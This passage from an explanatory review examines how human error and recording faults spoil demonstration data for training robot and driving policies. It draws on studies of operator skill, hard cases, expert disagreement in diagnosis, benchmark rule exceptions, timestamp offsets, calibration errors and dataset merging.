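The mixed sets contain all 100 demonstrations from the better operators, plus 100 others. Adding the worse operators' demonstrations lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 12 percentage points, despite doubling the data. It raised the success rate of the policy with memory by about seven points. One plausible reason is that a policy with memory can use recent movements to identify which operator's style an attempt resembles and keep to it, while a policy without memory blends several styles.

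The same study suggests that another hundred good recordings would have helped more than a hundred poor ones. With 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, the policy with memory reached a success rate of 84.0%. The comparison is loose because that operator was a different person. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues reported each policy's best success rate at any point in training, averaged over three training runs.

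The study is now five years old. Later results from Guo and colleagues on time limits and mixed operators suggest that slowness and differences in style, as well as errors, explain part of these gaps. Policies have also changed, and most now output several actions at a time and start from a large pretrained model.

In a newer comparison, Yamaguchi and colleagues controlled for outright failure by training each diffusion policy on 100 successful demonstrations. With 20 seconds per attempt, policies trained on the experts' demonstrations succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with about 48% for policies trained on demonstrations from novices who had seen the same ordinary hand. Deleting failed attempts therefore did not make the novices' data equal to the experts'. The novices' successful attempts were less direct, with the wrist travelling about two metres on average, against 1.55 metres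 for the experts.

The novices who saw the coloured thumb and index finger produced the most successful demonstrations of any novice group. However, when the policy trained on their data observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points, it succeeded only 46.3% of the time, slightly less than with data from the novices who saw the ordinary hand. When the policy instead observed the dots on the hand and two points on the mug, it succeeded 57.3% of the time with the same data, the highest rate for any novice group by one percentage point. A display that helps operators succeed may lead them to rely on cues that the policy does not receive. An operator's success rate is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a policy can learn from the recordings.

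### Are flawless demonstrations the best ones?

An expert who inserts a pen into its cap in one smooth movement leaves very little evidence of how to do it. Most of the recording shows the arm travelling through empty space, and the alignment is over in a moment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, express the problem by splitting the training penalty in two:

L = (1 − α) L_transport + α L_alignment

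Here α is the fraction of frames that the operator spends on alignment, which was about 0.1 in the fluent pen-cap demonstrations. If the alignment and transport penalties start out equal, halving the alignment penalty reduces the total only as much as cutting the transport penalty by 5.6%, even though alignment determines whether the pen goes in.

The researchers asked operators to move normally through empty space but to slow down near contact, make small corrections, and occasionally approach slightly off-centre and then recover. These "deliberate" demonstrations raised α to about 0.5. Policies trained on them inserted the pen 75% of the time, compared with 35% for policies trained on the fluent demonstrations.

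The study's more detailed results are less dramatic than those numbers. In a controlled comparison on the researchers' own model, with 100 demonstrations of each kind, the pen-cap success rates were 26.7% and 46.7% (four and seven successes in 15 attempts). Across all six tasks, the rates were 44.4% and 56.7%. With π0.5, the robot model that Maniformer also used, the success rate on the two hardest tasks rose from 10.0% to 36.7% (from three to eleven successes in 30 attempts). Success rates rose with both models, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

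Deliberate demonstrations could help simply because they contain more frames of alignment. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this by giving the critical frames in the fluent recordings more weight in training, so that the 22 alignment frames per demonstration counted as 88, close to the 95 in the deliberate demonstrations. Reweighting raised success over the six tasks from 44.4% to 48.9%, compared with 56.7% for deliberate demonstrations. The researchers conclude that deliberate demonstrations help mainly by showing more positions from which the robot must recover, which reweighting cannot add. This fits what is known about compounding error, but the remaining gap of seven successes in 90 attempts could be due to chance.

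Operators made those off-centre approaches on purpose. An accidental error followed by a correction can teach the same thing, but behaviour cloning copies the error along with the correction. A simple calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a policy trained only on clean demonstrations misses its grasp with probability m and never recovers. If a fraction c of the demonstrations contain a miss followed by a second attempt, a policy that samples its actions will also copy misses at about that rate. Its total chance of missing becomes 1 − (1 − m)(1 − c). If it recovers from a miss with probability r, keeping the flawed demonstrations pays when

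[1 − (1 − m)(1 − c)](1 − r) < m

Suppose c is 7%, close to the share of expert bottle demonstrations with an error. If the policy already misses 10% of its grasps, the flawed demonstrations help as long as it recovers from more than about 39% of its misses. If it misses only 1% of its grasps, it must recover from more than about 87% of its misses. Recoveries are therefore most valuable for difficult movements that the policy often gets wrong by itself. The calculation assumes that copied misses are independent of the policy's own, and ignores the time a second attempt takes.

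The recording also has to include the correction. Robomimic has a dataset for Can, the task of moving a can between bins, with one successful and one failed human demonstration from every starting position. Cloning with memory reached 70.0% success on that data, compared with 92.0% on the worse operators' ordinary demonstrations of the same task, which were clumsy but ended in success.

A policy learns little from some corrections, even when they succeed. If delayed video made the operator overshoot, the recorded images show the hand already past the target while the command still moves it forward. With a delay of 200 milliseconds and 30 rows recorded a second, about six rows pair a state with the operator's response to an earlier one. Copying those rows doesn't help a policy that runs without the delay. The Maniformer team advises developers to fix the cause of such corrections and keep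 them out of training where possible, but to retain purposeful movements, such as leaning over to look or steering around an obstacle.

A developer can treat parts of a recording differently instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Wang and colleagues kept demonstrations with errors and marked where each error started and ended. They used these labels to train a model to estimate how far a task has progressed, with target values that fall during an error and rise again during the recovery. A developer could use the same labels to train a policy on the second grasp while ignoring the movement that made the first one fail. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so their work does not show how much better it would be than keeping the whole recording.

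## Why do errors gather in hard cases?

Skilled people make few errors on average, but many of those errors occur in hard cases. These are situations in which even a skilled demonstrator often acts wrongly or experts disagree about the right action. A few wrong records damage a policy far more when they all come from the same situation.

### What makes a case hard

A task can demand more precision than the person has. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) describe an operator steering a robot arm to put a disk on the pole of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The disk's hole is 15.6 mm wide, 2 mm wider than the pole. At the default control scale, which sets how far the robot moves for each centimetre of hand movement, the operator succeeded about 40% of the time. The difficulty also depends on the controls. The robot's typical sideways deviation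 during alignment was 6.5 mm when it moved twice as far as the hand, and 2.4 mm when it moved half as far.

Sometimes the person can't see what matters. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, present a collection of difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, and their search criteria include pedestrians whom an obstacle or bad weather makes hard to see. A driver who brakes late for such a pedestrian may have done as well as anyone could. (A cue that the driver saw but the camera missed is a recording fault instead.)

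Drivers can have little time to react in hard cases, such as those in the same collection where a cyclist loses control near the car. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react travels almost 14 metres before braking.

Rare situations are hard because nobody gets much practice at them. Xu and colleagues searched logs of about 6.4 million miles of driving for scenes such as animals, furniture or floodwater on the road. Automatic criteria selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. A dataset also contains few good records of a rare situation to outweigh a bad one.

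Finally, experts may disagree about the right action even with plenty of time and a clear view. The best measurements of this disagreement come from medical diagnosis.

### Wrong labels that depend on the situation

Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, consider producing demonstrations cheaply by hiring people to label existing images, such as the view from a car, with an action for each. They distinguish two kinds of wrong label, which they call action noise. In state-independent noise, the probability of recording the label ã depends only on the right action a, and is written Pr(ã | a). In the simplest version, with K possible actions and a noise rate of ε, the right label is recorded with probability 1 − ε and each wrong one with probability ε/(K − 1), so an empty road and a confusing junction are equally likely to be mislabelled. In state-dependent noise, the probability also depends on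 the state s, and is written Pr(ã | a, s), so a particular mistake can be more likely at a particular junction.

No real annotators took part in the main experiments. The researchers trained a software expert to land a simulated spacecraft in a task called LunarLander, recorded 50,000 steps and replaced some of the actions. They then trained policies by behaviour cloning, with these average scores:

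| Wrong labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-independent | 175.6 | 177.4 | 37.7 | −72.4 |
| State-dependent | 189.2 | 113.8 | 2.2 | −159.7 |

State-dependent noise did more harm when at least 20% of labels were wrong, but scores varied so much between the five training runs (standard deviations of up to 178) that this table is weak evidence. The contrast was much clearer with batch-constrained Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of actions but keeps to those likely in the data. With 40% wrong labels, it scored 197.7 under state-independent noise and −116.9 under state-dependent noise, with standard deviations of about 6 and 4. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 165.8 and 59.8. Results on Atari games, with a third method, were mixed, and in one game, Hero, policies scored higher under state-dependent noise at both noise rates tested.

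The way the researchers built the noise suggests why state-dependent noise can be worse. LunarLander has four actions. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each of the three wrong actions gets about 13% of the labels, while the right action gets 60%. If the state determines which mistake occurs, one wrong action can get nearly all of the 40%, which reduces the right action's lead from 47 percentage points to little more than 20. A network trained on limited data is then more likely to learn the wrong action.

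Real hard cases could be worse than this simulation. Yu and colleagues drew each record's chance of error at random around the overall rate, regardless of the state. The state influenced which wrong action appeared, but no state was consistently harder than another, so the right action usually remained the most common in every state.

### A small share of errors can be a local majority

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 state-action pairs, and 100 of them come from one hard situation, in which the operator releases a mug into a box whose rim hides the mug's base. The right release height is 2 cm above the floor of the box. In 60 of the 100 pairs, the operator misjudges the height and lets go at 7 cm. Every other pair is correct. The corruption fraction is 0.6% across the whole dataset but 60% in the hard situation.

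In the hard situation, a policy that averages the demonstrated actions learns to let go at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 cm. One that outputs the most common action lets go at 7 cm, and one that samples from the demonstrated actions lets go at 7 cm six times in ten. More data of the same kind would not change this. If the 60 errors had instead fallen at random across all 10,000 pairs, the hard situation would contain fewer than one error on average, and the policies would handle it almost perfectly.

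Testing on more recordings by the same operators would not reveal the problem. In another 10,000 pairs with the same errors, a policy that always let go at 7 cm in the hard situation and acted correctly elsewhere would match 9,960 of the recorded actions. A policy that was right everywhere would match only 9,940. A developer who chose between them by prediction accuracy would choose the wrong one. If every attempt at the task includes this release, that policy could fail every time despite its 99.6% accuracy.

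The majority vote fails here only because the errors are alike. Hard cases often lead people to err in the same direction, for example because an object's base is hidden or the video is delayed. A network might still do better than the arithmetic implies if it treats the hard situation like similar, easier ones that the operators handled well.

When errors gather in hard cases, human error comes closer to the worst case in the formal definition of corruption, where an adversary can spoil every record of one crucial moment. A robust training method whose guarantee depends only on the overall corruption rate, ε, can meet that guarantee and still get that moment wrong.

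### What discarding failures leaves behind

Developers often keep only successful demonstrations. Suppose an operator attempts an easy version of a task 100 times and succeeds 95 times, then attempts a hard version 100 times and succeeds 40 times. Discarding the failures reduces the hard version's share of the data from 50% to about 30%. This leaves the policy with less data on hard cases, even though it probably needs more examples of them.

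The remaining successes may also be lucky. Suppose the operator attempts the hard version 100 times. Twenty attempts use a sound technique that works 80% of the time, and the other 80 use a poor technique that works 30% of the time. The sound technique produces 16 successes and the poor one 24, which gives the overall rate of 40%. After the developer discards the failures, 60% of the remaining recordings show the poor technique.

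Filtering still helps, because it cuts the poor technique's share from 80% to 60%. A policy that samples from the filtered recordings would succeed 50% of the time (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%), more often than the operator does. But a policy that copies the most common technique would always use the poor one, and succeed only 30% of the time.

In the Tower of Hanoi task, a policy trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in 54% of 50 attempts, more than the operator's 40%. Useful filtering would produce this result, though the operator may have used a finer control scale for those demonstrations. When Yan and colleagues added 25 more full demonstrations, the success rate rose to 60%. When they instead added 25 short corrections, which the operator recorded when the policy got into difficulty, it rose to 86%. The corrections took 227 seconds to collect, compared with 474 for the full demonstrations.

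The corrections also revealed that the first policy had trouble grasping the disk, which the researchers had not expected. It succeeded at the grasp 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the insertion, the step operators struggled with. The steps people find hard are therefore not always the ones where a policy needs more data.

### Expert disagreement in diagnosis

A model can learn diagnosis from doctors' decisions, with a biopsy image as the state and the diagnosis as the action. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared 6,900 readings of breast biopsies with the diagnoses of a panel of three experts and found that 75.3% matched. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, according to a summary in the *PLOS Medicine* editorial *Progress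 in Medicine* (2015). A dataset of such readings could look fairly reliable overall while about half of its labels for atypia contradicted the panel.

Specialists disagree on the hardest cases too. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 expert breast pathologists whether atypia was present in ten biopsies, chosen because a local group had failed to agree on them. Average agreement was 64.1%. All 13 agreed on two biopsies, and they split 7 to 6 on two others. The diagnosis affects a patient's care in Britain, where a woman with flat epithelial atypia, one of the types in question, has a further procedure and then usually annual mammograms for five years, while a woman without atypia returns to routine screening.

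After the experts discussed the cases in two meetings and voted again, agreement rose to 77.2%. In one case, a 10 to 3 majority for atypia became a 6 to 3 majority against it. Only nine experts voted the second time, but absences cannot explain the whole reversal, because at least three of the six who voted against atypia had changed their minds. If the later view was right, collecting more initial opinions would only have made the wrong label look more secure.

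### Drivers who break the rules

Driving datasets have a similar problem, because the recorded driver may have broken a rule, for a good or a bad reason. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving policies, checks each planned path against rules on matters such as collisions, traffic lights and lane keeping. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added an exception in the benchmark's second version, so that a policy is not penalised for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. The paper's example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. The exception also covers scenes in which the map or labels are wrong. *CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a new driving model, still used the exception in November 2026.

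This exception applies often. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked 103,288 NAVSIM training scenes and found that the human driver scored zero on at least one rule in 12,576 of them (12.2%).

| Rule | Scenes in which the human scored zero |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 |
| Driving direction | 876 |
| Time to collision | 18 |
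| At-fault collision | 10 |

These numbers do not measure the rate of human error. A driver fails the lane-keeping rule by staying more than half a metre from the centre of the route for 20 consecutive steps (about two seconds), which a careful driver might do to give a parked lorry more room. Some of the scenes that drivers handled worst are also probably missing, because NAVSIM's documentation describes a filter that removes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8 overall on an earlier version of the test. A few scenes with apparent at-fault collisions remain.

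Waymo's researchers judged driving policies against several rated paths instead of treating the recorded path as the only right answer. At a critical moment in each scene, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A policy receives the score of a rated path if it stays close to that path, and the score falls quickly as it moves further away. Three seconds ahead, at speeds above about 40 km/h, it can be up to one metre to the side without losing points. A policy 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would get 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, for that moment.

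Xu and colleagues compared these scores with the usual measure, the average distance from the recorded path, for 19 submitted results and found the two only loosely related. HMVLM strayed further from the recorded paths than many other models but ranked near the top with the raters, while WayNet stayed very close to the paths but scored lower than most. The comparison shows that closeness to a recorded path can be a poor measure of good driving in hard scenes. It does not measure human error, because the recordings include autonomous as well as human driving.

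### Is disagreement error?

If each case has one right answer, some of the disagreement between diagnoses must be error. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier findings on pathologists who read the same breast biopsies again after six months. They agreed with their own first diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% for atypia. At least one reading was therefore wrong in 47% of the atypia pairs, an error rate of at least 23.5% per reading. Further evidence can also settle a dispute. In one of El Sheikh and colleagues' cases, the original slide did not show enough, and the first vote was 8 to 5. Extra staining then revealed a population of abnormal cells that convinced the group that atypia was present.

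On the opposite view, some cases have no single right action, or none that current criteria can identify. El Sheikh and colleagues had no reference diagnosis and did not try to determine who was right. Their experts disagreed on whether a loss of the cells' normal orientation was a sign of atypia or a sign against it. Shared rules seem to help only a little. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists from three countries graded an early, non-invasive breast cancer in 425 women. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.58 among those who used British guidelines. According to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, many pathologists were frustrated when some readers took the 75.3% agreement in the study by Elmore and colleagues to mean that a quarter of diagnoses were wrong.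 Their objection is reasonable, because a panel's diagnosis is also an opinion. Accepting several answers is even easier in driving, where slowing down and changing lanes may both be safe.

When experts disagree on a hard case, sometimes one of them is wrong and sometimes both answers are sound, and a split vote doesn't show which. A developer learns more by asking the same expert again or getting better evidence than by adding votes. Developers need to know the difference so that they can correct errors and keep both answers when both are sound.

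If developers assume that the human driver was right, they can label bad paths as good. One program that produces training labels for driving models uses the same exception as NAVSIM. It rates 16,384 candidate paths in each scene, and if the human driver broke a rule, it marks every candidate as having obeyed that rule. In the lane-keeping cases, a median of 14,391 candidates had failed before this change. Guo, Yang and colleagues found that the candidates whose result changed from fail to pass typically strayed about six metres from the centre of the route at their furthest point, so a driver's half-metre swerve could excuse a path that left the lane entirely.

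They tested a model trained on these labels by giving it pairs of paths, only one of which kept to the lane. The model ranked the lane-keeping path higher about 71% of the time in scenes where the exception applied, compared with 98% in similar scenes where the exception did not apply. Brief further training with the original labels improved lane keeping in the affected scenes by 2.5 to 3.5 points, but it made successive plans less consistent, and the overall driving score did not clearly change. Cao and colleagues had themselves warned that the exception could hide important failures, because human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety". A developer who cannot tell whether the driver or the rule was wrong could leave that rule out of training for the scene, to avoid teaching the model that every path obeyed it.

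## How does recording equipment spoil a good demonstration by accident?

Faulty equipment can spoil the record of a demonstration that the human performed correctly. Many recording faults are systematic errors. A late clock or a badly calibrated joint affects every row the robot records until somebody corrects it, whereas a human slip usually spoils about a second of one recording.

### Camera images with the wrong time

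A camera needs time to expose an image and send it to the computer, which needs time to process it. If the computer stamps the image when it arrives, the stamp is later than the moment the image shows. Hong (2026), in *SyncHeC*, writes the relation as

τ = t − Δt

Here t is the time stamped on the image, Δt is the offset, and τ is the moment the robot was actually in the position shown. Software that matches images to joint readings by timestamp picks the reading from t instead of the correct one from τ.

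The offset on Hong's main robot, measured with an LED and an oscilloscope, was 87 milliseconds. Across four depth cameras it ranged from 66 to 115 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second covers about 4.4 cm in 87 milliseconds, so the recorded image shows the hand that far behind the position given by the joint readings. The error disappears when the hand is still and reverses when the hand moves the other way, so shifting the image by a fixed distance would not correct it.

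Late timestamps can also spoil camera calibration, which finds the camera's position relative to the robot. One way to calibrate is to film the arm while it moves. Hong tried this with EasyHeC++, an earlier method that doesn't account for delay, and it misplaced a fixed camera by 3.92 cm. When Hong first shifted the timestamps by 87 milliseconds, the error fell to 0.43 cm. Hong's own method estimates the camera position and the timing offset together. It uses 6.5 seconds of video of the moving arm and adjusts both values until a computer-generated image of the robot matches the video. For the fixed camera, its offset estimate was within about 3 milliseconds of the measured value.

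Hong then tested whether the correction helps trained policies. Six types of policy learned six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, from 50 demonstrations per task. Hong trained each policy twice on the same recordings, with and without the correction, and applied the same rule when the policy ran. Both versions of each policy attempted the task from the same 50 starting arrangements.

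Over the 1,800 matched pairs, the correction raised successes from 681 to 827, or from 37.8% to 45.9%, a gain of 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 9.9). The average gain ranged from 4.3 points for ACT, a fairly small transformer policy, to 11.7 points for π0, a large pretrained model. Hong trained only one policy per task, policy type and condition, so the interval does not cover variation between training runs. However, all 36 combinations of task and policy type improved, which would be very unlikely if luck in training explained the result.

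The correction improved the policies even though it replaced the latest joint reading with an earlier one that matched the image, so agreement between the two inputs seems to have mattered more than having the newest data. The gain did not come from removing a difference between training and use, because the uncorrected policies had the same offset in both. Hong left the timing of the actions unchanged, so the trials do not measure the harm of pairing an image with the wrong action. A constant delay of that kind may do little damage if the robot has the same delay when the policy runs, but a new camera driver or computer could change the delay. Hong advises recalibrating if the offset drifts by more than 20 milliseconds.

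Some recording software compares the timestamps from different devices. The system described in *Open TeleDex* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this at every step and marks the data invalid if the timestamps differ by more than a set limit, for example 100 milliseconds. This check catches a device that has stalled, but it cannot detect a camera whose timestamps are all 87 milliseconds late, because they can still agree with those from the other devices.

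### Missing, frozen and repeated data

*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes recording more than 80,000 hours of demonstrations with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. Streaming video lost frames when the wireless connection was unsteady, so the team stored the recordings on drives attached to the robots.

A lost frame does the most harm when software matches images and joint readings by their position in the file. If a camera taking 30 images a second loses three, every later image moves up three places and is paired with a joint reading taken 100 milliseconds too early. In *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), reviewers discarded any sequence with three or more dropped frames to avoid such misalignment.

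Joint readings can stall too. When a stream has not updated, the software that Takanami and colleagues use repeats the last value. Suppose a file has ten rows a second, and the joint readings stall for half a second while the arm moves. Five rows then show the same arm position next to images of a moving arm. If a developer calculates actions from the change in position between rows, the file will show no movement during the stall, then a single movement several times too large when the readings resume. Takanami and colleagues mark each value as new or repeated so that users can find these rows.

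A frozen camera, one of the equipment faults that Hou and colleagues' inspectors look for, causes the opposite problem. The joint readings change while the image stays the same, so the policy has no visual cue for when to act. But deleting every still passage could remove useful actions, because the arm may be holding its position while the gripper closes. *UniWAM* (2026) describes a filter that identifies still passages by comparing images, joint readings and commands, and keeps moments such as the gripper closing even if the image hardly changes.

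These faults are common in large datasets. In *ZERITH V2.5*, Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026) checked 130,688 recordings from ABC-130K, a public collection of robot demonstrations. In 73.0% of them, the non-image data had gaps short enough to repair, and another 5.1% had gaps too long to repair. About a third had overlapping timestamps, and 2.6% failed a check for lost camera frames. Filtering alone left 2,363 hours of usable recordings. Filling gaps and realigning the data raised this to 2,864 hours.

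Some of the data in the extra 501 hours is estimated. The team filled gaps of up to 14 frames by interpolation, which calculates missing values from those on either side. At 30 frames a second, a 14-frame gap lasts almost half a second, long enough for a finger to touch an object and bounce off without the contact appearing in the repaired data. Han and colleagues did not measure how individual repairs affected the success of trained policies.

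Recordings made without a robot have similar problems. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) is a collection of phone videos of skilled work for training robots. In 5.5% of its episodes, at least one gap between frames was more than 1.5 times the normal length. Timing drifted by a median of 17 milliseconds over an episode, but by 155 milliseconds or more in the worst 5%. Nobody has measured the offset between the phones' cameras and their motion sensors, so the dataset could contain timing errors like the one on Hong's robot.

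### Joints with the wrong zero point

A robot measures the angle of each joint from a zero point set during calibration. If the zero is wrong by 4°, every reading for that joint is 4° too high, so 30° reads as 34°. For a shoulder joint, that error shifts the calculated position of a hand half a metre away by about 3.5 cm.

The effect on training depends on how the dataset stores actions. If an action is a target angle, the recorded target is wrong by 4° too. If an action is a change in angle, the error cancels. With q₁ and q₂ as the true angles at two successive moments and b as the constant offset, the recorded change is

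(q₂ + b) − (q₁ + b) = q₂ − q₁

The action is then correct, but the joint reading that the policy receives as input is still wrong.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested this with actions stored as changes in angle. In the task, a robot's left arm takes a test tube from a rack and hands it to the right arm, which inserts it into another rack. The study added constant offsets to the readings of 14 joints in accurate demonstrations, with different offsets for different batches, to imitate recordings from several badly calibrated robots. It then trained π0.5 on four mixtures of 100 demonstrations and ran 30 trials with each. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in the precise part of the task.

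| Training data | Do the offsets average to zero? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accurate | No offsets | 63.3% |
| 25 accurate, 75 with offsets | No | 66.7% |
| 100 with offsets | No | 26.7% |
| 100 with offsets in opposite directions | Yes | 20.0% |

The policy still worked when only a quarter of its demonstrations had the same zero points as the robot used in the trials. Replacing those 25 demonstrations with ones whose zero points were offset cut success by 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 59).

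Making the offsets average to zero across the dataset did not help, because they are in the policy's inputs, which training does not average. Suppose half the recordings read 4° too high and the other half 4° too low. When the joint is at 30°, the recordings show 34° or 26°, never 30°. A robot with accurate readings then gives the policy a combination of image and joint reading that is in none of the recordings. Accurate demonstrations help because they contain that combination.

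Opposite offsets would also cause trouble if the actions were target angles, because a policy that samples its actions could choose a target that is too high or too low. A policy that relied mainly on joint readings could avoid this problem. If one robot's file shows a movement from 30° to 35° and another's shows the same movement as 34° to 39°, the policy can learn from both files to add 5° to the current reading.

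In a separate test, the Maniformer team ran a policy on a robot whose joint zeros differed from those of the robot that recorded the demonstrations. All 30 trials failed. The team suggests that the policy tolerated a large share of miscalibrated training data because it learned to rely more on images, though they did not test this directly. But a wrong zero on the robot in use affects every joint reading the policy receives, leaving no accurate ones to compensate.

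These experiments used one model and mostly artificial offsets, and real calibration errors may be less regular. But Takanami and colleagues found the same fault in their own fleet, where joint-sensor offsets made policies drift slowly. They corrected the offsets for each robot separately so that all the data they converted afterwards would not contain them.

### Views that miss what the operator saw

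In the Maniformer test described earlier, where a block was outside the robot's initial view, the policy reliably chose the correct arm only if operators had made the robot look for the block first. In a third version of the test, operators saw only what the robot's camera showed, but they already knew where the block was and reached for it without looking.

| How operators found the block | Correct arm | Picked up and placed |
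|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position in advance | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look for it | 100% | 60% |

Giving operators the robot's view was not enough, because an operator who has just set out the objects for the next recording knows where they are and may act on that knowledge before the camera shows them. More recordings of this kind cannot help, because the same image would still be paired with a left-hand reach in some and a right-hand reach in others.

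Looking first improved the choice of arm but apparently not the handling of the block. Assuming an attempt could succeed only with the correct arm, policies that chose correctly then succeeded about 67%, 75% and 60% of the time in the three versions. With so few trials, these rates don't clearly differ. If the block leaves the picture when the robot straightens up, a policy that receives only the latest image loses the cue again, so the Maniformer team recommends keeping earlier images where a decision depends on them.

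### Empty actions at the start of a file

BridgeData V2 is a public collection of about 60,000 robot demonstrations. The 2024 paper on OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, reports that the collection's original version contained many rows in which the recorded action was zero, an instruction not to move. These included the first row of every demonstration. A model trained on the unfiltered data often predicted zero, and the robot froze. Removing the first row of each demonstration before training stopped the freezing in most cases.

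One empty action at the start of a 40-row demonstration is only 2.5% of the data, but it can easily make zero the most common action at the starting position. Nothing moves during an empty action, so the first two rows show almost the same scene, one with a zero and the other with a real movement. About half the records of the starting position therefore contain an identical zero, while the rest contain movements in different directions, depending on where the object is.

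A policy that always outputs its most likely action then keeps the arm still, receives the same image and outputs zero again. If it sampled its actions instead, with a one-half chance of zero each time, it would wait only one extra step on average. Policies that output several actions at a time should also freeze less often, because later actions in the sequence would move the arm.

RT-2-X, a proprietary robot model, had the same problem because its developers had trained it without removing the empty rows. The OpenVLA team could not retrain it for their comparison, so they made the robot carry out the model's second most likely action, a workaround that RT-2-X's developers had also used. The robot performed much better, which suggests that the model had learned the right movement but ranked it below the zero action. The OpenVLA team still thought that retraining on clean data would have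 worked better.

Some later datasets still have faults like this. Han and colleagues found several kinds of fault when they prepared three public collections for training in 2026. In another public collection, ABC-130K, only 0.06% of recordings needed repair because of still passages.

| Dataset | Faults found |
|---|---|
| RoboMIND 2.0 | Corrupted files, positions recorded as zero, action values that duplicate the state, control delay |
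| AgiBot World Beta | Gaps in the actions, inconsistent gripper units, a delay of about one second |
| RoboChallenge | Misaligned images and actions, long still passages |

Duplicated values can amount to empty actions if actions are target positions, because a target equal to the current position leaves the robot where it is. A policy trained on such rows could learn to stay still even though the file contains no zeros. Han and colleagues do not report how many recordings in these three collections had each fault, so the table shows that the faults persist but not how common they are.

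Developers can also remove too much. *Phoenix* (2026) describes a procedure that trims still passages from both ends of a recording but keeps four of the still moments as context. The procedure sends recordings with no movement to a reviewer.

### What goes wrong when developers merge datasets

A correct file can become wrong when a developer combines it with others. Zero means "stay still" in a dataset that stores changes in position, but "go to the zero position" in one that stores targets. A program that reads both as targets turns a pause into a sudden movement.

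Gao and colleagues list four things that must match before developers merge datasets: coordinate frames, the meaning of commands, timing, and robot configuration. In their example, one dataset records measured positions 15 times a second, relative to the robot's base, and another records commanded movements 10 times a second, relative to the camera. In the second dataset, a command to move 1 cm per step moves the robot at 10 cm per second. If a developer treats that dataset as having 15 steps a second, the same command moves the robot at 15 cm per second. Converting the data can also permanently lose detail, such as a brief contact that falls between two new time steps.

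Gripper values are easy to misread because datasets can use different units. One dataset might record the opening as a fraction from 0 to 1, and another in metres, from 0 to 0.08. If a program reads the metres as fractions, a fully open gripper at 0.08 looks almost closed. Datasets can also differ in which way their axes point. *UniWAM* rotates each dataset's coordinates where necessary so that positive x always means forward. Without this correction, the same image could be paired with a forward movement in one dataset and a sideways movement in another, and a policy trained on squared error would learn the average, a diagonal movement.

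Missing information forces developers to discard data. *SCAP* (2026) reports that its largest exclusions from a merged training set were 2,421 hours that lacked the position of the robot's hand and 2,001 hours that the team could not validate. These recordings may have been accurate, but nobody could confirm it.

The faults that checks find in merged data can look rare. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports an audit of 10,208 hours of recordings. The recorded hand position disagreed with the position calculated from the joint angles in 0.93% of frames, and the state and the action moved in inconsistent directions in 0.07% of frames.

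These percentages can miss corruption because each check tests for only one kind of disagreement. If software had calculated the recorded hand position from the same miscalibrated joints, both positions would be wrong by the same amount and the frame would pass. When the audit compares states and actions, it also allows for shifts of up to 15 frames in either direction, so a recording made at 30 frames a second can pass with a constant half-second delay. Gao and colleagues similarly say that good metadata, the notes on units, timing and equipment that accompany a dataset, make a mismatch detectable but do not prevent it.

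A recording can have the wrong label even if every measurement in it is accurate. A recording of a robot picking up a cup may be labeled "pick up the bottle", and the policy then learns to connect those words with the wrong object. To catch such errors, Takanami and colleagues automatically compare the instruction with the recorded movement.

### Recordings made in a web browser

Collecting demonstrations through a web browser is cheap, but developers have little control over the contributors' computers. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 50,000 demonstrations in which members of the public steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. The raw recordings contained jitter, stalled samples and corrupted records. Sometimes the lists of states and actions had different lengths, so the software could not match each action to its state.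 Some failed attempts were also labelled as successes, so the team tested for success again on its own computers.

The browser could also record too slowly, at six to eight rows a second. At seven rows a second, a hand moving at 20 cm per second travels almost 3 cm between rows. Zhao and colleagues smoothed the movements and interpolated them to 20 rows a second, so about two thirds of the rows contain estimated positions.

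They measured what this processing did by replaying the recordings in simulation.

| Version | Rows per second | Mean jerk | Replays that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 11.59 | 100% |
| Smoothed | 5 | 2.92 | 91.4% |
| Smoothed and interpolated | 20 | 2.22 | 86.2% |

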